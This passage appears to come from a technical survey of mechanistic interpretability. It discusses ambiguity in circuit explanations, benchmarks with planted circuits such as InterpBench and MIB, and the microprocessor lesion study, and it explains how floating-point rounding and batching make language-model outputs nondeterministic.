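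Wu and colleagues proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on $S_5$, three times faster than by running every input. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. This favours their explanation, though it would be more convincing if supporters of the earlier ones had also tried and failed to get a guarantee. The remaining 55% of networks may work differently, or the proof may be too crude for them. Wu and colleagues also report that Yip and colleagues (2024) explained in more detail how ReLUs combine the sines and cosines in modular addition, and used this to bound the error without checking every pair of inputs.

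*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple. An unrestricted alignment map that works as a lookup table should also be hard to turn into a compact proof, because checking the table would take about as long as running the network on every input. But a compact proof guarantees only the network's accuracy, and doesn't rule out a different explanation that leads to an equally short proof.

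### How many explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations in networks so small that they could enumerate the candidates, and found many that passed the usual tests. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe the result as a many-to-many relationship between algorithms and circuits, in which one circuit can fit several algorithms and vice versa. The tests don't single out one explanation, whether researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network or start with a circuit and then interpret it.

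A hand-built network shows how quickly explanations multiply. Let $x$ and $y$ be 0 or 1, and let the network answer "different" if the sum of these four units is above 0.5:

$$h_1 = h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y), \qquad h_2 = h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x).$$

A circuit gives the right answer on all four inputs if it contains at least one of $h_1$ and $h_3$ and at least one of $h_2$ and $h_4$. Nine of the 16 subsets qualify, and four of those have only two units and fail if either is removed. Each unit in these four circuits has two readings. For example, $h_1 = 1$ can mean that "$x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0" is true, or $h_1 = 0$ can mean that "$x$ is 0 or $y$ is 1" is true, if we adjust the last step to match. Each circuit therefore has four readings, which gives 16 perfectly accurate two-unit explanations in total.

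Some of this ambiguity is minor. The four readings of a circuit differ only in what they call true, so most people would count them as one explanation. The completeness test from the GPT-2 study also rules out eight of the nine circuits. If we remove $h_1$ from both the full network and the circuit of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the circuit fails on (1, 0), but the network still gets this input right because of $h_3$. Only the circuit with all four units passes the test. The competing explanations here result mostly from using a weak test. The dispute over $S_5$ was harder to settle because both groups had tested their accounts more thoroughly.

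### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva propose the easier goal of finding out whether two networks use the same algorithm, without identifying it. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Then they compare each network's activations with those of its own variant and those of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variant, which gives a score, called *congruity*, near 1. The score is near 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant.

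Researchers tested the congruity score using six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. The researchers built 100 networks for each algorithm, so they knew which networks used the same one. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected broader similarities.

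Sun and Toneva then applied it to language models on the indirect-object task. Average congruity was 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could therefore study Pythia's 160-million-parameter model in place of the one with 2.8 billion. However, they used circuits from the earlier studies to decide which parts of the models they could safely change, so their findings are not entirely independent of those studies. If a circuit leaves out something important, the variants may not share the original's algorithm.

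### What month is six months after August?

A complete analysis of a small network can at least suggest what to look for in a large one, but the large one may work differently. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B has to name the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, then converts 14 to February. Language models represent the months in a circle, and small networks do modular addition on circles, so one might have expected Llama to move six steps around a circle of twelve.

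The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month changed the answer as predicted in nearly 100% of tests. Just after it, this swap succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the answer now worked. The results were similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, even though the researchers ran a separate search for each task, which suggested that one mechanism handles all four.

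To test this, the researchers moved activations between tasks. When they patched activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Such patches worked about as often as the model normally gets month questions right. In the other direction, patching from a month question into a sum produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. After these patches, the model gave different numbers for month questions with sums of 9 and 21, although the answer to both is September. Both sums have the same position on a circle of twelve, so the activations must have contained the sum itself.

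These results are more convincing than a high score from one search, because the searches never used the swaps between tasks and so could not have been fitted to them. Other researchers had got misleading results from the same model when they fitted a map to look for a carry in addition. The model often fails when the answer passes the end of the year, as with twenty months after October. Patching from month questions that it had answered wrongly still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result to a month.

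Llama does use circles for the addition, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. A circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, much like one of the two paths in Claude's addition. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find these circles in ordinary sums, then used the same directions to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. The edits worked only when they were ten times as strong as the natural signal, so the model may also rely on something else. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The sines and cosines from the small networks therefore helped find the mechanism, but the obvious guess about the algorithm was wrong.

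## Tests of the methods on systems whose workings are known

The two groups that disagreed about the $S_5$ networks couldn't check their explanations against a known mechanism, because nobody had designed those networks. Researchers can test their methods by taking a system whose mechanism they already know, analysing it as if they didn't, and comparing the result with the real mechanism. Randomised controls are similar, except that the known answer is that the network has learned nothing, so they can expose false discoveries but not omissions.

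Suppose the real circuit has 20 connections and a method reports 25, of which 15 are real. Then 60% of the reported connections are real, and the method has found 75% of the circuit. Many methods instead score every connection in the network. Researchers then use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate real connections from the others. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### A processor running three games

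The best-known test of this kind is in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead to an account of the chip like the one electrical engineering students learn. In that account, the chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and the gates are made of transistors.

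Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed its circuit, including 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to simulate it running real games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall with nobody playing, so the behaviour they studied was little more than the games starting up.

In their lesion experiment, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

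| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These add up to 3,511, one more than the paper's total.)

Calling some of the 186 transistors "Donkey Kong transistors" would be a mistake, as an invented example shows. Suppose that forcing a certain transistor on makes an adder always carry a 1 into the 16s column. The adder still gives 17 for 9 + 8, which requires that carry anyway, but it gives 23 instead of 7 for 5 + 2. If only Donkey Kong's start-up code contains a sum like 5 + 2, only Donkey Kong fails, even though the transistor does the same job in all three games. A fourth game might need it too. If the experimenter had forced the transistor off instead, the sums that do require the carry might have failed, and the transistor might have looked specific to a different game.

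The lesion result is a true causal claim, since Donkey Kong wouldn't start with that transistor stuck on. But it doesn't show what the transistor does, and it is a poor basis for predicting what would happen with any other program.

The other analyses used only recordings of activity. Neuroscientists often plot a *tuning curve*, which shows how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightnesses. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

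They then looked at correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors acted independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Recordings from real neurons show the same pattern. The pattern is evidently not much of a guide to function, because it also occurs in a chip, whose design is completely different from a brain's.

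Dimensionality reduction gave more accurate results. Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six signals and compared these with 25 known signals in the chip. Two of the six matched different phases of the clock that synchronises the chip, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct but, like a successful probe, they don't explain the computation, such as how the chip follows an instruction or adds two numbers.

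### How fair was the test?

Jonas and Kording address the objection that a processor isn't a brain. They agree that neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, that brains do much more in parallel, and that evolution doesn't work like a small team of engineers. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor, it is deterministic, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it.

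Besides size and noise, a processor differs from a trained network in where its task-specific information is stored, and this affects what the lesion result shows. Everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's program, which the processor reads from memory. The same chip runs every game, so no transistor could be specialised for Donkey Kong. A trained network has no separate program. Training shapes its weights to do particular tasks, so some of its components may be specialised. The experiment therefore shows that lesions can wrongly suggest that a part is specialised, but it doesn't show whether they would identify parts that are.

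Another possible objection is that better experiments were available. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would be far more informative if the experimenter also controlled the exact code the chip was running. They used whole games because neuroscientists rarely have that control over a brain. An experimenter could run many small sums on the faulty adder and would find that the answer is 16 too high exactly when the lower digits shouldn't carry, which would come close to identifying the transistor's job. Researchers who study neural networks can easily do such experiments with interchange interventions. The study didn't test these, so it is strong evidence only against the naive use of the methods it did test, which Jonas and Kording say was their target.

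*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes testing the same methods on trained networks. It argues that we should at least be able to describe a network more briefly than by listing all its weights and activity, and that neuroscientists should want to know if their tools can't do this. However, a trained network has no published design, so researchers can check an account of it only with further experiments.

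### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. For example, a program might calculate, at each letter of a text, what share of the letters up to that point are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head then averages the marks. For the text "axbx", the results are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler sets every weight without training, so the researcher knows what each one is for.

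These compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that they never store several features in overlapping directions. A method could do well on them by exploiting this sparsity. *Tracr* acknowledges that they are unrealistic and says that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model this way.

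### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. In this collection, called InterpBench, 85 transformers follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects.

They started from interchange intervention training, an existing technique in which the researcher decides in advance which part of the network should hold each variable of the program. Training makes the same swap in the program and the network, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce any difference between the two outputs. Distributed alignment search instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the map between the program's variables and the parts of the network.

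The weakness is that training never tests the parts with no assigned variable. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the network adds up three parts:

$$A = 3x + 2, \qquad B = x, \qquad C = -x .$$

Only $A$ belongs to the circuit. For $x = 1$, the output is $5 + 1 - 1 = 5$, which is right. If we give $A$ the value it has for $x = 2$, the output is $8 + 1 - 1 = 8$, which also matches the program. But giving $B$ its value for $x = 2$ changes the output to 6, although $B$ isn't supposed to matter. Gupta and colleagues found effects like this in networks trained with the original technique. Their stricter version also swaps the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. They trained each of the 16 networks in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right result 100% of the time on validation data.

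Even so, the circuit is "known" only in terms of swaps between inputs. Parts outside it can still contribute a constant amount to the output, which a swap doesn't change. When Gupta and colleagues set parts to zero instead, some parts outside the circuit affected the output. They say this may mean the circuits aren't entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

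They then tested five ways of finding circuits automatically. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, was the most accurate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of each removal instead of carrying it out. EAP did poorly, but a refinement called EAP-IG, which uses gradients from several points between two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC also clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier comparisons, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand in ordinary models, had shown no clear difference between these two methods.

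Some of this may be a side effect of the training. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect performance. Small gradients would make plain EAP work less well on these networks, but not necessarily on others.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), mostly from ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, and answering simple multiple-choice and school science questions. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding a variable in the activations.

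Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the circuit track mostly measures faithfulness. Let $m$ be the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a second, altered input. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If the model scores 3, the fully replaced model scores −3 and the circuit scores 2.4, then $f = 5.4/6 = 0.9$. The researchers calculate $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve of $f$ against size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A circuit that scores 4.2 has $f = 1.2$, which improves CPR but worsens CMD, because the circuit now favours the right answer more strongly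 than the model does.

The benchmark also includes one network with a planted circuit, for which the researchers could calculate an AUROC. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2, indirect objects, CMD | Qwen, indirect objects, CMD | Qwen, multiple choice, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
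| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Mueller and colleagues name the input version of EAP-IG as the best overall, but its lead is small. Its CMD, averaged over all eleven combinations of model and task, is 0.07, compared with 0.08 for plain EAP, 0.09 for the activation version and 0.72 for random circuits. A large gap separates these three methods from those that score whole components, which have to include all of a component's outgoing connections at once.

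Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, given that the attribution methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

### Finding a variable

In the second track, a researcher proposes an algorithm with a named variable and looks for activations that hold it. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The table gives the results for three variables in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

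| What the swap replaced | A city's continent | Position of the right option | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 75% (83%) | 77% (91%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected individual units | 68% (80%) | 66% (73%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64% (72%) | 58% (65%) | 38% (55%) |
| All the activations at one position | 53% (62%) | 46% (68%) | 35% (45%) |

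Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since DAS is the only one of these methods that uses the algorithm to construct its directions. Comparing the two middle rows is more informative, because both select from a ready-made list in the same way. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's own units. They may still be useful for discovering variables that nobody has thought of, since the benchmark doesn't test that.

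This track has no known correct answer either. The carry scores were at chance in Gemma and only slightly encouraging in Llama, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have a carry variable. They expected that beating these scores would require genuine progress, but the parasite features in Llama suggest that a flexible enough map could also beat them.

### Later scores

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. In the circuit track, entrants improved results a little by averaging the scores of several methods or by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. For example, the best CMD for multiple choice in Qwen fell from 0.05 to 0.04. One combination of methods reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2, so its circuits typically favoured the right answer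 much more than GPT-2 itself does. Such circuits may help improve performance, but the high score isn't a sign that they explain GPT-2 well.

The gains in the variable track were larger. Adding a non-linear step to distributed alignment search raised the average score for a city's continent in Llama from 75% to 84%, and for its country from 58% to 70%. It didn't improve the score for the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps may find variables that the model doesn't have, and call for more controls.

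*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) criticises the circuit scores CPR and CMD for giving a circuit with 1–2% of the components no more weight than one with 50–51%, although almost any ranking recovers the behaviour at the larger size. Its method, which scores groups of components together, found circuits that beat a rival method's on CMD. CPR gives higher scores for overshooting, which the rival's circuits tend to do. The paper also measures how much removing the circuit lowers performance and harms other tasks.

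Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They took known circuits from ten InterpBench networks and made many altered circuits of the same size by swapping some connections for others. They then ranked pairs of circuits by faithfulness, scored by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full network's on 100 prompts. To check this ranking, they also ranked the pairs by how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full network on 100 other prompts, with everything outside the circuit taking its values from a different input.

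When both measurements replaced the outside signals in this way, the worse of two altered circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 0.7–16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. When the faithfulness score replaced those signals with zeros instead, the range was 8.4–70.2%. In one network, using zeros gave an altered circuit a higher score than the planted one in 72% of comparisons, although in those cases the altered circuit matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

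The results with zeros probably exaggerate the problem, because InterpBench's training guarantees its circuits only for swaps, and zeroing also removes any constant contribution from outside the circuit. With ordinary replacements, the planted circuit seldom scored worse than an altered one, and when it did, the average difference in answers was always below half a percentage point. But errors were more common among circuits found by real discovery methods. On four tasks in ordinary language models, faithfulness measured with ordinary replacements was higher for the worse circuit in 13–24% of pairs. A small lead on a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one circuit is better than another.

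### From planted circuits to large models

A method's failure on a planted circuit is a reason to look for the cause before trusting the method elsewhere, but not enough to reject it. Gupta and colleagues go further and call InterpBench a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that can't find the circuits in its tiny networks won't give faithful results in the most capable language models. That seems reasonable because each network runs only one simple algorithm, but exact patching scored 0.28 on the benchmark's planted circuit, worse than guessing, and still had the best CMD of the methods in the table for GPT-2. Its GPT-2 circuit may be faithful without being the right one, or it may have failed on the planted circuit for a reason peculiar to that network.

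Success on systems whose workings are known doesn't reliably carry over to other models either. ACDC and EAP-IG were equally good on InterpBench. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared them on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to do as well.

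One likely reason for such differences is that planted circuits are unusually tidy. Large models use the same components for many tasks, and some of those components compensate for others. In GPT-2, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup name movers scored higher than the main ones (0.74 against 0.14) when later components were not held fixed. InterpBench's training discourages such backups, because a part that restored the old answer after a swap would make the network disagree with the program. A method can therefore recover every planted circuit without having to handle a backup.

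Known circuits can also serve as training data. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a learned circuit finder, tests it on known circuits left out of its training, and leaves larger, real-world models to future work. Testing on those models matters more for a learned finder than for a method like ACDC, because a learned finder could learn patterns in how researchers plant circuits.

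Some evidence suggests that training alone can produce networks like the compiled ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed Tracr's procedure by rewriting a trained transformer as a RASP program. They then used interventions to find a small part of the program that was enough to do the task. This often produced a simple, readable program when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in its training. Their transformers were small and did algorithmic and formal-language tasks, so the result strengthens the case that Tracr and InterpBench are realistic models of similar networks, but not of a language model that answers science questions.

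## Hardware experiments and a fault in a deployed service

Compiled transformers are unusual because researchers choose what each activation stands for. But even in a trained network, engineers set the rules that map the chip's voltages to activations, so we can see what has gone wrong when the hardware doesn't follow them.

### From voltages to activations

The designed scheme has three steps.

1. A high voltage counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0.
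2. A number format turns groups of bits into numbers. Language models often use *bfloat16* (BF16), which has 16 bits: one for the sign $s$, eight for an exponent $e$ and seven for a fraction $m$ between 0 and 127. Apart from a few special patterns, the number is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1 + m/128).$$

3. The compiled program determines which place in memory holds which activation, for example the 300th number in layer 12.

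In BF16, the pattern 0 10000111 0000000 has exponent 135 and fraction 0, so it represents $2^8 = 256$. In FP16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, the same pattern represents 3.75. As an integer, it is 17,280. The voltages are the same in all three cases, and 256 is the right reading only because engineers designed the circuits and software to treat the pattern as BF16.

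In *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), Horsman, Stepney and colleagues call the rule about high and low voltages a choice by the system's designers. On their account, computer users encode a problem in a physical system, let the system change, and decode the result. To add 1 and 2, users set voltages that stand for 01 and 10, let the hardware run, and read off 11. This works only if the hardware gives the same answer as doing the sum on paper, or one close enough for the purpose. Causal abstraction similarly requires that translating before running and translating after running give matching results.

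Horsman and colleagues set four requirements for a computer:

- a well-tested theory of the device;
- a representation that people can use both to encode inputs and to decode outputs;
- at least one physical operation that turns input states into output states;
- agreement between the physical and the abstract route.

Something must also do the encoding and decoding, though it needn't be human or conscious. This rules out the warm stone from the triviality arguments, because nothing encoded a chess position in its temperature.

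The account also helps to separate designed schemes from fitted ones. A physicist starts with an object, such as an atom, then proposes a mathematical description and tests it, whereas a computer designer starts with the description and builds an object to match. *When does a control system compute?* (2026), which uses the same framework, distinguishes systems engineered to behave in a certain way from natural systems that scientists model. By this standard, interpretability researchers are in the physicist's position, even though their object is a machine, because they fit the scheme from activations to concepts after the network has been trained.

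One practical difference is what we blame when the two sides disagree. If a chip adds 2 and 2 and stores 5, the chip or its software is faulty, and we don't change the number format to make the answer right. If $w\cdot a^{(12)} + b$ is positive but the model calls the review negative, we suspect the formula first, because the model may be working as it always does.

A designed scheme still has to be implemented correctly. Horsman and colleagues describe how programmers turn decimal addition into binary addition and then into machine instructions. Programmers can prove each of these steps correct, but they have to test whether the physical device carries out the instructions. For a neural network, a compiler performs many of these steps, and compilers and kernels (the programs that carry out single operations on a chip) often use approximations to save time.

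### Why the order of addition matters

Between 256 and 512, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 2 apart. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. The order of addition therefore changes the result:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.$$

Real kernels often add at higher precision, such as 32-bit FP32, and round only the final result. Both orders then give 258. Higher precision reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders gives FP32 results that differ in their final bits. Rounding back to 16 bits can then enlarge such a difference. For example, totals of 256.9999 and 257.0001 become 256 and 258.

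The order of additions can change from one request to the next because a server processes several users' requests together, in a *batch*. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* how this affects matrix multiplication, where each output is a sum of many products. A kernel may add all the products for one output in sequence, or divide them among several groups of processing units and combine the partial sums. The second method, *split-K*, is useful for small batches because it employs units that would otherwise be idle.

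Suppose the products are 256, 0, 1 and 1, and the kernel rounds to BF16 after each addition. Adding them in sequence gives 256. Adding the first two and the last two separately gives 256 and 2, which add up to 258. Other people's requests can therefore change the result by changing the order of addition, even when the user's text and the weights stay the same.

In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that varying server load is the main reason language models give different answers to the same prompt at *temperature zero*, the setting at which a model always chooses the most probable next word. The load changes the batch size, and a kernel that gives identical results every time it processes the same batch can give different results for batches of different sizes. Previously, a common explanation was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025)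 quotes the company's conclusion, which says the problem also affects models running on ordinary processors and on Google's TPU chips.

### How a rounding error changes an answer

Most rounding errors have no visible effect because the most probable next word is usually far more probable than the others. Yuan and colleagues give an example where the top candidates were close. Two runs of a model had produced the same text up to one point, where the most probable next words were as follows.

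| Next word | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". The ratios between "have", "need" and "'m" are almost the same in both runs, so the change seems to be confined to the score for "know". The ratio of two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores (logits):

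$$\frac{p(\text{know})}{p(\text{have})} = e^{\,z_{\text{know}} - z_{\text{have}}}.$$

In the first run, the two scores differ by $\ln(49.75/43.91) \approx 0.125$. In the second, they are almost equal. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, the answers may have diverged because one score changed by the smallest step the format allows there.

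The difference then spreads without further rounding errors, because the model reads the word it has just chosen as part of its input. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct one at a time, then again in batches whose size depended on traffic, and compared the first 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of each answer. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but for most requests almost none matched between the first difference and the second.

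Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both continuations are presumably acceptable, so a different answer isn't always a worse one.

### Twelve settings, three number formats

In their June 2025 study, Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test results. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems at temperature zero. Two were *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The tests covered 12 settings, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The researchers repeated the tests in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

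The table shows the standard deviations of accuracy (in percentage points) and length (in tokens) across the 12 settings, for two models on two mathematics tests.

| Model and test | Accuracy: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 | Length: BF16 / FP16 / FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| The same model, MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 2,774 / 2,090 / 139 |
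| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |
| The same model, MATH500 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 | 124 / 41 / 3 |

The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, unlike the Llama model. Long answers contain more places where two words can be nearly tied, and Yuan and colleagues also found that the gap between the top two words was often very small in reasoning models. The length limit was 32,768 tokens for reasoning models and 2,048 for the others, so the reasoning models' answers could vary much more in length.

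AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems. Many answers can also differ with little change in accuracy. On MATH500, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers differed between settings in BF16, but its accuracy varied by only about one point. In FP32, 2.2% of the answers differed.

Higher precision didn't reduce the variation in every comparison. On AIME'24, the other reasoning model had a standard deviation of 6.00 points in FP16 and 4.60 in BF16. However, FP32 was the most consistent format in all the temperature-zero results above, as we would expect if rounding causes the differences. The study didn't include models with more than 70 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size in the largest commercial models.

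When Yuan and colleagues sampled words at random and averaged the accuracy over several runs, the averages still varied across settings, usually more in BF16. With 64 runs on AIME'24, however, the DeepSeek model varied more in FP32 than in BF16 (0.74 against 0.37 points), which they attribute to the small number of problems.

### Two ways to make outputs repeatable

One remedy is to use more precise numbers, so that changing the order of addition seldom changes the chosen word. Full FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between settings.

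Thinking Machines Lab instead used *batch-invariant kernels*, which add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. The rounding errors remain, but they are the same each time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 repeated runs with these kernels gave bit-identical outputs. In 50-trial tests described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving program SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs in its normal mode and only one in its deterministic mode.

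A fixed order makes the kernels slower because they can't adapt to the batch. *CoRun* (2026) gives the example of a batch of four, which already contains enough work to keep the chip busy, but a fixed kernel still splits the sums and has to recombine them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts the total overhead at about 61.5% for the first version from Thinking Machines Lab and 34% for SGLang's. Gond and colleagues measured a larger loss in SGLang when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. All 11 then had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

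LLM-42, an alternative from Gond and colleagues, generates the answer with ordinary fast kernels and then checks it in blocks of fixed size. The fixed size keeps the order of addition the same during the check. If the check gives a different token, the system goes back to the last token that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

A serving program decides which tokens to process together and which earlier results to reuse, so the model's input can vary between runs even when the order of addition is fixed. *Vosti* (2026) therefore argues that repeatability has to cover the whole system, since invariant kernels can't make up for wrong input from the serving program.

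Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model defines a distribution over answers, and that showing one fixed answer hides the others, including rare and dangerous ones. They recommend keeping the distribution and the meaning of the answers stable, without requiring outputs to be identical bit for bit. Their argument is mainly about evaluating models, and it doesn't give researchers a reason to accept uncontrolled rounding differences in an experiment. They agree that identical outputs are valuable for finding faults.

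The two runs in the "know" and "have" example behave similarly if behaviour is described by the function $p(y \mid x)$, since they give "know" probabilities of 49.75% and 46.64%, but differently if it is described only by the word the model outputs. An interpretability study that counts flipped answers can therefore mistake a small numerical change for a large effect when the model's top two answers are nearly equally likely. Running the unmodified model at several batch sizes would show how many answers flip without any intervention.

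### A network that computed with rounding errors

In the examples so far, rounding disturbed a computation that the network's equations already described. In 2017, OpenAI reported a case where rounding was part of the computation. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. Without rounding, a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single one can, which is why ordinary networks put a non-linear step such as ReLU between them.

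OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that has no non-linear step in its equations but uses very small numbers. The smallest normal FP32 number, $\mu$, is $2^{-126}$, or about $10^{-38}$. The format can represent some smaller numbers, but the software rounded them to zero in most operations. For $a = 0.4\mu$, $b = 0.5\mu$ and $c = 1/\mu$, both $(a+b)c$ and $ac+bc$ equal 0.9 in ordinary arithmetic. If the chip rounds $a+b$ to zero before it multiplies, the first expression gives 0. Rounding to zero then acts as a threshold, which is a non-linear step.

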